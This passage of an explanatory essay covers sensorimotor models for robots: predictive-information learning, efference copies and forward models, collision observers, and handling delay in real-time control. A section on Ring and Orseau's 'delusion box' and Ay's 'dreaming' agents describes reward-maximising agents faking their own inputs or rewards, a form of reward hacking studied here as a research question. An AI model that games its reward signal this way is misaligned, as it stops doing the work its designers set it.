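The chains scored lower than the lone robots but were more coordinated. A chain of three moves only if at least two of its robots push in the same direction. Each controller could detect the others only through their effect on its own wheels, so all the coordination passed through the physical world, as the diagram requires. When each wheel had its own controller, the controllers learned to keep the current direction with a probability of about 0.6. If a single controller reversed, the other robots dragged its wheel along and the chain kept going. The chain of five with separate wheel controllers explored the arena fastest, followed by the chain of three.

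The lone robot with two controllers reached 1.80 of a possible 2 bits in a different way. When a wheel was turning fast, its controller commanded any of the other three speeds. Inertia let the wheel slow only a little before the next reading, so the reading was "slow, same direction" whatever the command had been. The controller then commanded the fast speed again with probability 0.95. The readings therefore alternated predictably, and occasional changes of direction added variety. This robot had no direct link, and its body was part of the world, yet its high score came from its body's inertia. It eventually covered the whole arena, so it had not withdrawn completely from its surroundings.

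Even the current sensor in the stall example offers an opportunity of this kind. Suppose the motor is free, and the robot restarts it after every low reading and lets it run after every high one. With the earlier figures for a free motor, high and low readings mostly alternate, and the score is about 0.69 bits out of a possible 1. A robot that keeps its motor running scores 0, because each reading is independent of the one before. A robot that maximises predictive information would therefore do better to keep restarting its motor than to drive.

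Results from more complex robots are more favourable. Martius and colleagues simulated a flexible ring with 18 joints, each controlled by a single neuron that sensed only that joint. The ring began to roll, climbed over an obstacle and reversed when it hit a wall. It stopped when the experimenters switched off the adaptation. They also placed a humanoid robot with 17 joints in four environments: on flat ground, hanging from an elastic cord, attached to a high bar and stuck in a narrow pit. The robot always began with the same controller settings. After 40 simulated minutes, controllers from the same environment resembled each other more than those from different environments, so the surroundings had shaped the controller even though the robot sensed only its own joint angles.

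These robots used their bodies' regularities without losing contact with the world, but none of them had a direct link from command to sensor reading. The experiments therefore show what can happen when commands affect readings only through the body. They do not test Ay's claim about what would happen with a direct link.

A later study was less encouraging about the measure itself. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, added predictive information to the reward for a set task, to see whether it would help simulated robots learn. They ran three experiments:

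- A cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, a task that conflicts with the measure because a balanced pole gives almost constant readings. Over 100 runs per setting, the bonus sped up roughly the first 4,000 of 10,000 learning updates, but the improvement was not significant.
- A six-legged robot had to walk as far as it could on flat ground. The bonus made no noticeable difference over 100 runs of 250 updates each.
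- Another six-legged robot had to climb out of a trap, and earned a task reward only once it was outside. Here the bonus helped a great deal early on.

For the trap, the researchers counted the updates the robot needed before it could get five metres beyond the walls, averaged over 30 runs. The bonus in this comparison had a weight of 1%.

| Height of the walls | Updates without the bonus | Updates with the bonus |
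|---|---|---|
| No walls | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

In the long run, however, the robots with the bonus did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. The researchers concluded that they could not generally recommend adding one-step predictive information to a reward in this way. They also tried a bonus for H(S) alone, which rewards varied readings but leaves out the term that rewards predictability, the term that gives an agent a reason to dream. Predictive information did no better than this simpler bonus in any of the experiments, and did worse in the pole task.

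### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider a similar danger in an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that stands between it and the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program d that the box applies to the inner environment's output. If the inner environment produces oᵉ, the agent observes d(oᵉ). At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

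They argue that three of their four kinds of agent would use the box to deceive themselves. An agent that maximises a reward signal would program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It would do so once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1 / (2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. An agent designed to make its observations meet a goal would program the box to produce such observations, and an agent designed to predict its input would program it to produce something easy to predict. The fourth kind, which seeks knowledge, learns nothing from output it has programmed itself, so the ideal version would not consistently use the box.

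Predictive information combines the aims of the last two agents. An agent that only wanted to predict could keep its reading constant, but a constant reading has no predictive information. Ay's dreaming agent therefore has to vary its false input, which the four-state cycle does easily. The delusion box is also part of the environment, so an agent can deceive itself even when the modeller counts the whole mechanism as part of the world.

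*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes making the agent's utility depend on its model of the environment rather than directly on its input, so that the agent gains nothing by faking the input. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one would also face simpler dangers, such as mistaking a weapon for a harmless object.

A standard POMDP already has this feature, because the reward R(s, a) depends on the state and the action. If an action makes the sensor show a pleasant pattern whatever the state of the world, O(s′, a, o) is the same for every s′ and cancels out of the belief update. The agent then believes what it would have believed without looking, and has no reason to take the action for the sake of the pattern. A direct arrow from actuator to sensor is therefore harmless to an agent with a correct observation function and a reward of this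 kind. The dreaming comes from an objective defined on the sensor readings, so Ay's warning applies only to agents with such an objective.

### What it costs to include the body

Enlarging the state makes a POMDP harder to solve. According to Lauri and colleagues, exact methods that compute a complete policy in advance suit problems with up to a few dozen states. Storing the last action in the state turns a problem with 12 states and 10 actions into one with 120 states. But the agent knows its last action, so only 12 of the 120 states can have a nonzero probability at any moment, and updating the belief takes no more work than before. Storing the last action also doesn't change the number of plans that an exact solver may have to compare, because that number depends on the numbers of actions and observations.

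Physical variables that the agent cannot observe directly require more computation. Ten levels of motor speed and ten of motor temperature multiply the number of states by a hundred, and the agent may be unsure about all of them. Merging states that the agent could never tell apart would help, but Ay and Löhr prove only that a suitable smaller model exists and do not give a method for learning it.

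schip666 raised a more practical objection. An agent could in theory work out the state of its body from what it senses of its surroundings, but schip666 expected this to be very noisy and to need a lot of computation. The remedy in the post is to give the agent sensors for its own bodily functions and treat them like any other sense. Such a sensor need not be perfect. If one reported correctly 95% of the time whether the motor had just started, the robot's estimates of a stall after a high current reading would be about 3% at a reported start and 44% otherwise, compared with 2% and 49% if it knew for certain.

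A designer could also make this sensor exact by having it report the command itself. This would restore the direct link for an agent that maximises predictive information, since the agent could cycle through its commands and read them back without error. The designer would then have to leave that sensor out of the measure or choose a different objective.

The robots in the chain experiments did have access to their commands, but only for learning. The learning rule of Zahedi and colleagues needs an estimate of how likely each next reading is, given the present reading and the action. Each controller forms this estimate by keeping a separate count for every pair of reading and action, so it must record the command it has just sent to its wheel. The diagram has no arrow for this record.

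## The view that the agent must keep track of its own commands

A robot may have a perfect model of how its sensors respond to each state of its body and still not know which state its body is in. Counting the body as part of the world makes the sensor model correct, but the controller never observes the world state directly. Some biologists and engineers therefore argue that the controller needs its own record of the commands it has sent.

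### The reafference principle

Physiologists who study reflexes ask how a stimulus produces a movement. In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) instead asked what the nervous system does with the stimulation that a movement produces. The same receptors in your skin and joints respond in the same way whether you shake a branch or rest your hand on one that the wind is shaking, but you need to tell the two cases apart.

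Their proposal was that each motor command leaves a copy of itself in the nervous system, the efference copy, which cancels the sensory effect of the movement. Hershberger (1998), in *Control Systems With A Priori Intentions Register Environmental Disturbances A Posteriori*, writes this as three equations. A is the total sensory input, Aᵣₑ the part that the animal's own movement causes, Aₑₓ the part with an outside cause, and EC the efference copy:

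- A = Aᵣₑ + Aₑₓ
- EC = Aᵣₑ
- Aₑₓ = A − EC

The best-known experiment used a fly inside a cylinder lined with vertical black and white stripes. When the cylinder turned, the fly turned with it, a reflex that keeps the view steady. When the cylinder stood still and the fly turned by itself, the stripes swept across its eyes in the same way. The reflex should then have turned the fly back, but the fly moved about freely. Either the reflex switches off during voluntary turns, or something cancels the stimulus.

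To decide between these, Mittelstaedt rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees about the long axis of its body and fixed it there. This reversed the direction in which the stripes appeared to move. The table gives the copy hypothesis's predictions for turns of one degree per second. Positive numbers mean image motion from the left eye to the right, which makes the fly turn clockwise.

| Head | What turns | A | EC | A − EC | Predicted reflex |
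|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Cylinder, clockwise | +1 | 0 | +1 | Clockwise, with the cylinder |
| Normal | Fly, anticlockwise | +1 | +1 | 0 | None |
| Rotated | Cylinder, clockwise | −1 | 0 | −1 | Anticlockwise, against the cylinder |
| Rotated | Fly, anticlockwise | −1 | +1 | −2 | Anticlockwise, adding to the turn |

A fly with a rotated head kept circling once it began to turn, and it moved normally again after Mittelstaedt put its head back. If the reflex had switched off during voluntary turns, rotating the head would not have affected those turns.

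The experiment rules out a reflex that switches off, but it doesn't establish that there is a copy of the command. According to Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, Mittelstaedt pointed this out a year later. A turning drive that simply adds to the reflex would explain the same behaviour. Let u be the speed at which the drive alone would turn the fly, and k the strength of the reflex. With the cylinder at rest, the reflex opposes the turn, so the fly's actual speed ω is u − kω, which gives ω = u / (1 + k). If k is 4, the fly follows a moving cylinder at 80% of the cylinder's speed, and a drive of five degrees per second still turns it at one degree per second when the cylinder is at rest. Rotating the head reverses the sign of the reflex, which then pushes the fly in the direction it is already turning. If k is above 1, the turn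 speeds up until the fly can turn no faster, even without a copy.

Heisenberg and Wolf found better evidence in tethered fruit flies. During a rapid turn, the flies ignored image motion in the direction the turn would cause but reacted strongly to motion in the opposite direction.

Roger Sperry reached a similar idea independently in 1950. As *A History of Corollary Discharge* (2020) recounts, Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other, and the fish swam in circles. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum (a visual area of the midbrain) that received input from the rotated eye, but not when he removed the forebrain, the cerebellum or the balance organs. Sperry concluded that visual signals meet a "corollary discharge" from the motor system in the tectum. But removing the tectum also breaks the ordinary reflex loop, so Mittelstaedt's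 later explanation fits this result too.

Sperry's term, corollary discharge, has proved more useful. An efference copy is strictly a signal for subtraction, whereas a corollary discharge may suppress a sensory response, enhance it or only mark the time of a movement. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, add that these signals can come from many levels of the motor system, including areas that only prepare a movement, so they need not be exact copies of the commands sent to the muscles.

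A human experiment supports the copy more firmly than the circling fly does. Hoffmann (2018), in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, describes how the physician Kornmüller paralysed people's eye muscles with curare and asked them to look to the right. Neither their eyes nor the image on the retina moved, yet they saw the whole scene jump to the right. A drive that only adds to a reflex cannot explain this, because the drive had no effect on the eyes. Only the command had changed. Subtracting the expected leftward shift from an image that has not shifted leaves a rightward shift, which is what the participants reported.

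### From a copy to a prediction

A literal copy of a command could not cancel the sensory effects of a movement. As Hoffmann points out, the command for an eye movement concerns the contraction of three pairs of muscles, while its result is a pattern of signals across the retina. To subtract one from the other, the nervous system first has to turn the command into a prediction of the signals that will result.

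Wolpert, Miall and Kawato (1998), in *Internal models in the cerebellum*, divide this job between two forward models. A forward dynamic model predicts the arm's next state from its present state and the command. A forward output model then uses that predicted state to predict the signals from muscles, joints and skin. The first model corresponds to the transition function T in a POMDP, and the second to the observation function O.

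Such predictions are useful because sensory feedback about the result arrives late. In a fast arm movement, it is usable only near the end. If a robot's sensor readings take three time steps to arrive, the newest one describes the body as it was three commands ago and does not reflect the effects of those commands. The controller can estimate the body's present posture only if it has stored them. Delay is perhaps the best argument for keeping a record of commands, because a more complete description of the body would not remove the need for one.

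Engineers can handle such delays with a Smith predictor, which uses the predicted state immediately for control and also keeps the prediction until the matching reading arrives, so that it can compare the two. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato suggest that the cerebellum may work like this, though they acknowledged in 1998 that there was no direct evidence that the cerebellum acts as a forward model.

There was already behavioural evidence that people combine commands with sensation. In an experiment reported in *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration* (Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, 1995), eight men each made 300 arm movements in the dark. Each participant saw his arm for two seconds before the light went out, then moved his hand left or right until he heard a tone. He then used his other hand to place a cursor where he thought his thumb was. On some trials a motor helped or resisted the movement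 with a force of 3 newtons.

The participants overestimated how far they had moved. The average error grew to 0.9 cm after about a second and then slowly shrank. The variance of their estimates rose over the same second and levelled off at about 2 cm². The helping force increased the average error, the resisting force reduced it, and neither changed the variance.

The researchers reproduced this pattern with a Kalman filter, which changes its estimate x̂ of the hand's position and velocity at the rate

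F x̂ + G u + K (y − H x̂)

The first two terms are the forward model, which predicts where the force u will take the hand. In the last term, y is the actual sensory signal and H x̂ is the predicted one. The gain K sets how much weight their difference gets. K is small at first because the participant has just seen his arm. As errors in the forward model build up, the filter relies more on sensation, which limits the error. Models that used only the commands or only sensation could not produce the rise and fall.

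The filter does not explain why people overestimate rather than underestimate. To reproduce the overestimate, Wolpert and colleagues had to assume that the internal model exaggerates the force on the hand. The evidence for a forward model is how the error changes over time.

A forward model also has to stay accurate. When muscles tire, the same command produces a smaller movement, and unless the prediction changes too, the animal will attribute the mismatch to an outside event. The psychologist Richard Held proposed in 1961 that a "correlation store" records how sensation varies with the commands. Hershberger replies that the store cannot do this because it receives only the total input A, and that an animal that could already isolate the self-caused part would not need a copy of its commands.

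This objection is overstated. If outside events are unrelated to a command, averaging A over many repetitions leaves the effect of the command plus a constant background, and the store can learn the difference between one command's effect and another's. Averaging fails when the events are related to the command. An animal that ran only when a predator was close behind would treat the predator's footsteps as part of the sound of running and cancel them.

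### Gating, cancellation and conditioning

A robot that knows its last command can use it in several ways, which differ in how they change the likelihood of the sensor reading in the belief update. A hypothetical robot has a motor that draws 1 A when running freely and 8 A when stalled. During a free start, the motor draws an average of 6 A for the short time it takes to gain speed. Each current reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 A, and 2% of starts are stalls.

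L(i | s, a) is the likelihood of a current i when the motor is in state s, either "free" or "stalled", and the last action was a.

- **Gating** sets L(i | s, start) to the same constant for both states. The constant cancels in Bayes' rule, so the robot believes after the reading exactly what it believed before.
- **Cancellation** subtracts the current m(a) that a free motor should draw after action a. The robot then judges the residual i − m(a) by one fixed rule, such as an alarm above 1 A, whatever the action was.
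- **Conditioning** uses the correct distribution for each combination of state and action: a normal distribution with mean μ(s, a) and standard deviation σ(s, a). This is the observation function O of the standard POMDP.

| Current at a start | Gating: chance of a stall | Cancellation: residual | Conditioning: chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 A | 2% | 0 A | less than 0.001% |
| 7 A | 2% | 1 A | 2% |
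| 8 A | 2% | 2 A | 98% |

If a motor is stalled from the beginning, a robot that gates its sensor cannot detect the stall until the start is over. With cancellation, the stall leaves a residual of 2 A, which is four times the standard deviation of the noise. A free motor would exceed that residual in only about three of every 100,000 starts. An alarm set at 1 A detects 98% of stalls at a start and gives false alarms on 2% of free starts.

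A robot with no record of its commands could detect the same stalls by sounding an alarm above 7 A, because a stalled motor draws more current than a starting one, but it would miss smaller faults. Suppose a rubbing wheel adds 2 A to whatever the motor is drawing. In steady running, the current rises from 1 A to 3 A, which is far below the current of a normal start, but the residual is again 2 A.

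Cancellation shows that something unexpected has happened, but not always what it was. A stall leaves a residual of 2 A at a start and 7 A in steady running. If the robot has learned from steady running that a stall means 7 A, it will classify a residual of 2 A as a free motor, since 2 is closer to 0 than to 7. The fixed rule also fails if the action changes the noise. With a standard deviation of 1.5 A during starts, the 1 A alarm would go off in a quarter of free starts. Conditioning would account for the extra noise and give only a 5% chance of a stall after a reading of 8 A.

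Both shortcuts are sometimes exactly right. Gating loses nothing if the reading has the same distribution in every state during the movement, as was nearly true of the current sensor in the earlier stall example. Cancellation loses nothing if the action shifts the reading by the same amount in every state and leaves the noise unchanged, provided the robot then weighs the residual correctly. The Kalman filter weighs it correctly for systems with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise, so in those systems von Holst's subtraction and Bayes' rule give the same result.

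The shortcuts also require less knowledge than conditioning does. A robot can gate a sensor if it knows when a movement starts and how long the disturbance lasts. Cancellation requires a prediction for each action. Conditioning requires a distribution for each action in each state, including states the robot may rarely have encountered, such as a stall.

### Collision detection in robot arms

Robot arms that work near people use a form of cancellation to detect collisions. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) surveys the methods, which engineers have used on arms, humanoids, flying robots and commercial products. The momentum observer is a common one.

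An arm's joints have a generalised momentum p = M(q)v, where q is the joint positions, v their velocities and M(q) the arm's inertia in that posture. If one ignores friction, the momentum changes at the rate

dp/dt = τ + Cᵀv − g(q) + τₑₓₜ

Here τ is the motor torque, Cᵀv accounts for the way the moving joints affect one another, g(q) is gravity, and τₑₓₜ is the torque from any outside contact. The robot knows or can calculate everything except τₑₓₜ. It could solve for τₑₓₜ directly, but it would then need the joints' accelerations, and calculating those from position readings amplifies the noise. The observer avoids this by comparing the momentum the arm has with the momentum it should have:

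r(t) = λ · ( p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ [τ + Cᵀv − g(q) + r] dt′ )

Differentiating this and substituting the expression for dp/dt gives dr/dt = λ(τₑₓₜ − r). The residual r is therefore a smoothed version of the outside torque, delayed by about 1/λ. If the model is exact and nothing touches the arm, r stays at zero however fast the arm moves.

The robot reports a collision when r passes a threshold. With λ = 50 per second and a threshold of 2 newton-metres (N·m), it reports a sudden contact of 10 N·m after 4.5 milliseconds and one of 2.1 N·m after about 61 milliseconds, but never reports one of 1.9 N·m. A higher λ gives a faster response but lets more noise through. The threshold has to exceed the residual that errors in the model of the arm produce, so no single threshold suits every arm. Designers can measure that residual on runs without contact and add a margin.

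Modelling errors can be large compared with such thresholds. If the arm picks up a 1 kg object that its model omits and holds it half a metre out to the side, gravity adds 4.9 N·m at the shoulder, and the robot reports a collision that hasn't happened. Unmodelled friction has a similar effect whenever a joint moves. The observer can also miss a real contact, because a push directed through a joint's axis produces no torque at that joint.

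*Real Time Collision Detection and Identification* (2018) separates detecting a collision from finding where on the robot it happened and how strong the force is. It also notes that a robot may brace itself against its surroundings on purpose, to save power or steady its movements, so even a residual that correctly indicates contact need not mean an accident.

A failing motor can also look like a collision. If the controller commands 10 N·m and the motor delivers 7, an observer that uses the commanded torque gives a residual of −3 N·m, as if something were pushing back. In the lecture slides *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, De Luca treats faults and collisions together, and defines isolation as distinguishing one fault from other faults and from outside disturbances.

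An observer that uses measured torque or current avoids much of this confusion. But the robot then senses its own body, as Ay's group would recommend, and doesn't need a record of its commands. The record matters more for robots that lack such sensors or whose sensor measurements arrive too late.

Learned methods predict from data instead of using the equations of motion. The 2026 detector of Zhu and colleagues makes its prediction without the latest readings. If the predictor received them, it could learn to predict the contact itself and subtract it, much as Held's store could learn to cancel a predator's footsteps. Giving less weight to joints that are hard to predict moves the method a step from cancellation toward conditioning.

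### Can an agent do without the record?

William Powers, a founder of the control-theory approach to behaviour, thought that von Holst had connected the circuit wrongly. In *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory* (2010), Powers starts from von Holst's observation that a fish can hold an unusual posture, such as lying on its side, and that its reflexes restore that posture after a disturbance. A negative feedback system with an adjustable target would do this. In Powers's account, the command is the target, and the difference between command and sensation is an error signal that goes to the muscles, not to higher centres as a report about the world. Hershberger agrees, and compares the animal to a thermostat, which keeps a house warm without first determining how cold it is outside.

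This shows that an agent can often act well without a record of its commands. Learning about the world can require such a record, as Hershberger's own examples illustrate. If a room stays at 72 degrees all winter, one can learn about the weather from the fuel bill but not from the thermometer. A scanning tunnelling microscope raises and lowers a needle to keep an electric current constant, and the picture of the surface comes from the needle's positions. In both cases the evidence about the outside world is in the system's own output, so someone has to record that output to use it.

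Ay's warning about dreaming agents does not rule out a record of the agent's commands, because the danger depends on where the record goes. If it enters the sensor stream S, an agent rewarded for predictive information can exploit it. If it goes only to the memory update, which becomes φ(c, a, s; c′), S contains the same readings as before and the agent gains nothing directly from reading the record back. The chain robots worked this way, since only the measured wheel speeds counted toward their score.

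However, the separation has to be complete. If an agent were rewarded for patterns in the residual and could also adjust its own forward model, it could create any residual it liked by making false predictions.

Mathematically, the standard POMDP already includes all of this, because its state estimator SE(b, a, o) takes the last action as an input. The action a corresponds to the efference copy, T and O together make up the forward model, and conditioning on a covers gating and cancellation as special cases. The biologists' claim is about how to build an estimator, which the formula does not specify. An animal's brain or a robot's program has to obtain the action a, learn T and O from experience, and store several past actions if readings arrive late.

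Not every agent needs a separate signal for its action a, since the memory of a deterministic controller already determines the action. The signal is necessary when the policy makes random choices, or when the part of the system that interprets sensory input has no access to the memory used to choose the action.

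## The view that the world does not wait for the agent to compute

A record of past commands helps an agent only if the agent can match each sensor reading to the command its body was carrying out at the time. This is easy in the standard POMDP because agent and world take turns. The agent acts, the world changes, a reading arrives, and the world does not change again while the agent computes. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an MDP as a model of "an agent interacting synchronously with a world". On the view in this section, this turn-taking is the underlying fault, and the absence of the action from some diagrams is a result of it.

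Zahedi and colleagues also assume, in their model of the sensorimotor loop, that no time passes between an event in the world and the agent's response. They point out that most simulators of mobile robots work this way, pausing the controller while they process the world and pausing the world while the controller computes. They add that in a more general setting, every variable would need its own time index.

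A real body keeps executing its last command while the agent computes the next one. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, receives 50 commands a second, and needs 100 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a new command. By the time that command is ready, the robot has carried out five others and travelled 10 cm. The new command therefore responds to an image taken 10 cm back, and the robot is already in the middle of another movement when the camera takes the next image.

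In the stall example, suppose the robot starts its motor, but its program processes the high current reading a few steps later, when the latest command is "keep running". If the program pairs the reading with that command, it will put the chance of a stall at 49% instead of 2% after an ordinary starting spike. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, accordingly says that a robot's software needs timestamps and a way to handle results that arrive too late.

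Some robots can make their interaction with the world turn-based by stopping. An arm that controls its position can hold still while it computes, but a robot in mid-stride cannot, and a ball that a robot is trying to catch keeps moving while the robot computes.

### Adding the pending commands to the state

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, consider three kinds of delay. Information about the state may arrive late, an action may take effect late, or the agent may incur the cost of an action late. For both constant and random delays, they reduce the process to an MDP without delays, which differs from the original only in the size of its state space.

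When each action takes effect after a fixed delay of d steps, the new state consists of the original state s and a queue of pending commands k₁, …, k_d. At each step the world carries out k₁, the other commands move up, and the agent's new command a joins the end:

T_d((s, k₁, …, k_d), a, (s′, k₂, …, k_d, a)) = T(s, k₁, s′)

All other transitions have probability 0. With four actions and a delay of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible queues, so a problem with 12 states becomes one with 12 × 1,024 = 12,288.

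The agent filled the queue itself, so the original state is still the only thing it is uncertain about. *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations* (1999) gives a matching result for POMDPs whose observations arrive k steps late. The agent needs only its belief about the state k steps ago and the actions it has taken since. It can then estimate the present state by applying T once for each of those actions, much as an animal might use a forward model.

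The larger state space matters more for choosing the next command. The best command may depend on the queue, so an agent that learns by trial and error may have up to 1,024 times as many situations to learn about. The queue also gives no new information about the world. A robot that knows its pending commands can allow for the 10 cm it is about to travel, but not for a person who steps into its path during the same 100 milliseconds.

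### Reinforcement learning without pauses

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from the rewards it receives. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways for such an agent to interact with the world. In the usual turn-based version, the agent sees the state s and chooses an action a, and that action produces the next state:

Pr(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s, a, s′) · π(a | s)

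In their real-time version, the old action a drives the world while the agent chooses the next action a′:

Pr(s′, a′ | s, a) = T(s, a, s′) · π(a′ | s, a)

The agent has exactly one time step to choose an action. The state s alone is no longer enough to predict the future, so the policy also takes the action in progress as input.

Ramstedt and Pal prove that a turn-based MDP can reproduce this process exactly if its states are pairs of a state and an action. This is the queue construction with d = 1. The stored action here is the one that acts on the world during the next step, whereas the last action that a modeller stores for the sensor is only a record of the past. They also prove a converse, that a real-time process can reproduce a turn-based game such as chess if the state includes a bit that records whose turn it is.

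Despite these equivalences, the real-time version can be harder to learn. Ramstedt and Pal trained Soft Actor-Critic, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, on simulated tasks, and it performed worse on the real-time versions. They had predicted this because a newly chosen action in real time affects neither the present reward nor the next physical state, so the algorithm needs two updates to learn what took one update in the original tasks.

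Ramstedt and Pal's own algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic, accounts for the one-step delay before an action takes effect, and it learned faster than Soft Actor-Critic in real time. In four of six tasks it also outperformed Soft Actor-Critic running with the world paused. Ramstedt and Pal suspect that this was because their algorithm used a single network both to choose actions and to evaluate situations. If so, the result is little evidence about the effect of timing.

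Xiao, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking While Moving*, allow the new action to take over partway through a step. Let H be the length of a step and t_AS the time the agent needs to capture the state and select an action. The expected long-run reward Q then depends on both the old action and the new one. Leaving out the timing inputs, their equation is

Q(sₜ, aₜ₋₁, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ₋₁) + γ^(t_AS/H) · E[Q(s′, aₜ, aₜ₊₁)]

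where s′ is the state after t_AS has passed. The first term is the reward that the agent collects under the old action while it is still choosing. Xiao and colleagues prove that repeated updates based on this equation still converge, provided that the learner receives the previous action and t_AS as inputs. They also tried a different input, the "vector-to-go", which is the part of the previous movement that remains when the robot observes the state.

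They tested these inputs on a simulated arm that picked objects out of a bin. All the versions below had a penalty for taking time.

| How the arm works | Extra input | Successful grasps | Length of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops before each observation | None | 91.5% | 121 s |
| Keeps moving | None | 83.8% | 97 s |
| Keeps moving | Vector-to-go | 92.6% | 83 s |
| Keeps moving | Previous action | 92.7% | 87 s |
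| Keeps moving | Both | 93.5% | 91 s |

The moving arm lost almost eight percentage points without information about the movement in progress, and adding either input made up the loss. The moving arms with extra inputs completed only about half of each commanded movement before the next command took over, so the name of a command can be a poor description of what the body did.

On a real arm, the version that stopped succeeded in 81.4% of grasps and took 22.6 seconds on average, while the moving version with the vector-to-go succeeded in 68.6% and took 11.5 seconds. That 13-point gap is large, though Xiao and colleagues call the success rates comparable. If a failed grasp only wastes time, the moving arm still does better, with about 3.6 successful grasps per minute against 2.2. Xiao and colleagues did not report results for a real moving arm without the vector-to-go, so the real-world test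 does not show how much it contributed.

### Planning the next movement during the current one

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into motor commands. To work without pauses or delay, such a network would have to finish computing within one control step, often 20 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls this practically unattainable. Most of these networks produce a chunk of future commands at once, so the robot can execute one chunk while the network computes the next.

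The new chunk may not fit the movement in progress. Suppose the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. If the robot switches halfway, the arm jerks from one path to the other, and averaging the two paths could steer the arm into the obstacle.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, deal with this by making the new chunk begin with commands from the old one. Their algorithm, real-time chunking, runs in the background while the robot moves:

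1. Once the robot has carried out a minimum number of commands, the program takes the latest observation and the unused commands from the current chunk.
2. It estimates the coming delay, d steps, as the longest of its recent delays.
3. It fixes the first d commands of the new chunk at their old values, because the robot will have executed them before the new chunk is ready.
4. It generates the rest from the new observation, keeping the result close to the old chunk where the two overlap.
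5. The robot switches as soon as the new chunk is ready, and the program records the actual delay.

The network generates a chunk by starting from random noise and refining it in several passes. At each pass, the program adds a correction that pulls command i toward its old value with weight Wᵢ. For a chunk of length H, of which the robot executes s commands before the next computation begins, the weights are:

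- Wᵢ = 1 for the committed commands, i < d;
- Wᵢ = c(eᶜ − 1) / (e − 1), with c = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1), for d ≤ i < H − s;
- Wᵢ = 0 for i ≥ H − s, where the old chunk has run out.

With H = 16, s = 5 and d = 4, the first four commands have weight 1, the weights of the next seven fall from 0.71 to 0.01, and the last five are unconstrained.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. The robot executed 50 commands a second, and each chunk contained 50 commands. The normal delay was about 6 steps, and they raised it to about 11 and 16 by adding artificial delays. They measured throughput, the share of a task completed per unit of time. Real-time chunking lost no throughput as the delay grew, while the throughput of a robot that stopped to compute fell steadily. Two methods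 that averaged overlapping chunks made the robot shake enough at the longer delays to trigger its protective stop.

Real-time chunking still finished tasks sooner when the researchers excluded the other robot's pauses from the count, so its advantage did not come only from avoiding those pauses. Differences on individual tasks are uncertain because each combination of task, method and delay had only 10 trials.

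The correction takes time to compute and so adds to the delay it is meant to handle. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, instead train the network to expect pending commands. During training they pick a delay d at random, show the network an observation and the first d commands of a correct chunk, and have it produce the rest. The network learns

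p(Aₜ₊d, …, Aₜ₊H₋₁ | oₜ, Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊d₋₁)

This policy takes the queue of pending commands as an input, as in the formal repair, but with an observation in place of the state. The larger number of states is less of an obstacle because the network does not store a separate entry for each queue. On a real robot that built boxes and made espresso, the new version matched the old one in success and speed, and cut the average delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds.

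A robot that knows its pending commands still does not know what has changed around it since the last image. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT-VLA*, use the computing time to check for such changes. Their program generates several candidate chunks from the old observation. One step before the switch, it takes a newer observation and picks the candidate that best agrees with what the network would now produce. They compared methods on 12 tasks in the Kinetix simulator, such as throwing, catching and balancing. The simulated robots control forces rather than positions, so they cannot hold still while they compute.

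| Success rate by delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chunks without adjustment | 75.1% | 71.1% | 58.7% | 48.9% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.3% | 84.8% | 75.0% | 62.2% |
| Training with pending commands | 88.5% | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.1% |
| PACT-VLA | 91.1% | 89.4% | 85.6% | 77.2% |

At a delay of one step, the "newer" observation is the one the program started from, so PACT-VLA's 1.8-point lead over real-time chunking must come from having several candidates. At a delay of four steps, the observation is three steps newer and the lead is 15 points. This suggests that a newer observation helps considerably, although having several candidates may also help more when the delay is longer. On three real tasks, PACT-VLA succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the same network switching chunks without adjustment.

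*FutureRTC* (2026) instead adds a module that uses old observations to predict what the robot will observe, and what state it will be in, when it executes the new commands. This module is another forward model, and it can be wrong about events that the old image gave no sign of.

Delay does less harm when the surroundings barely change. On LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, *FlashVLA* (2026) reports 97.8% success for a fast network with a one-step delay, against 96.9% for a standard network that stops to compute. The turn-taking assumption is a reasonable approximation for tasks of this kind, but a poor one for fast-changing tasks such as catching a ball.

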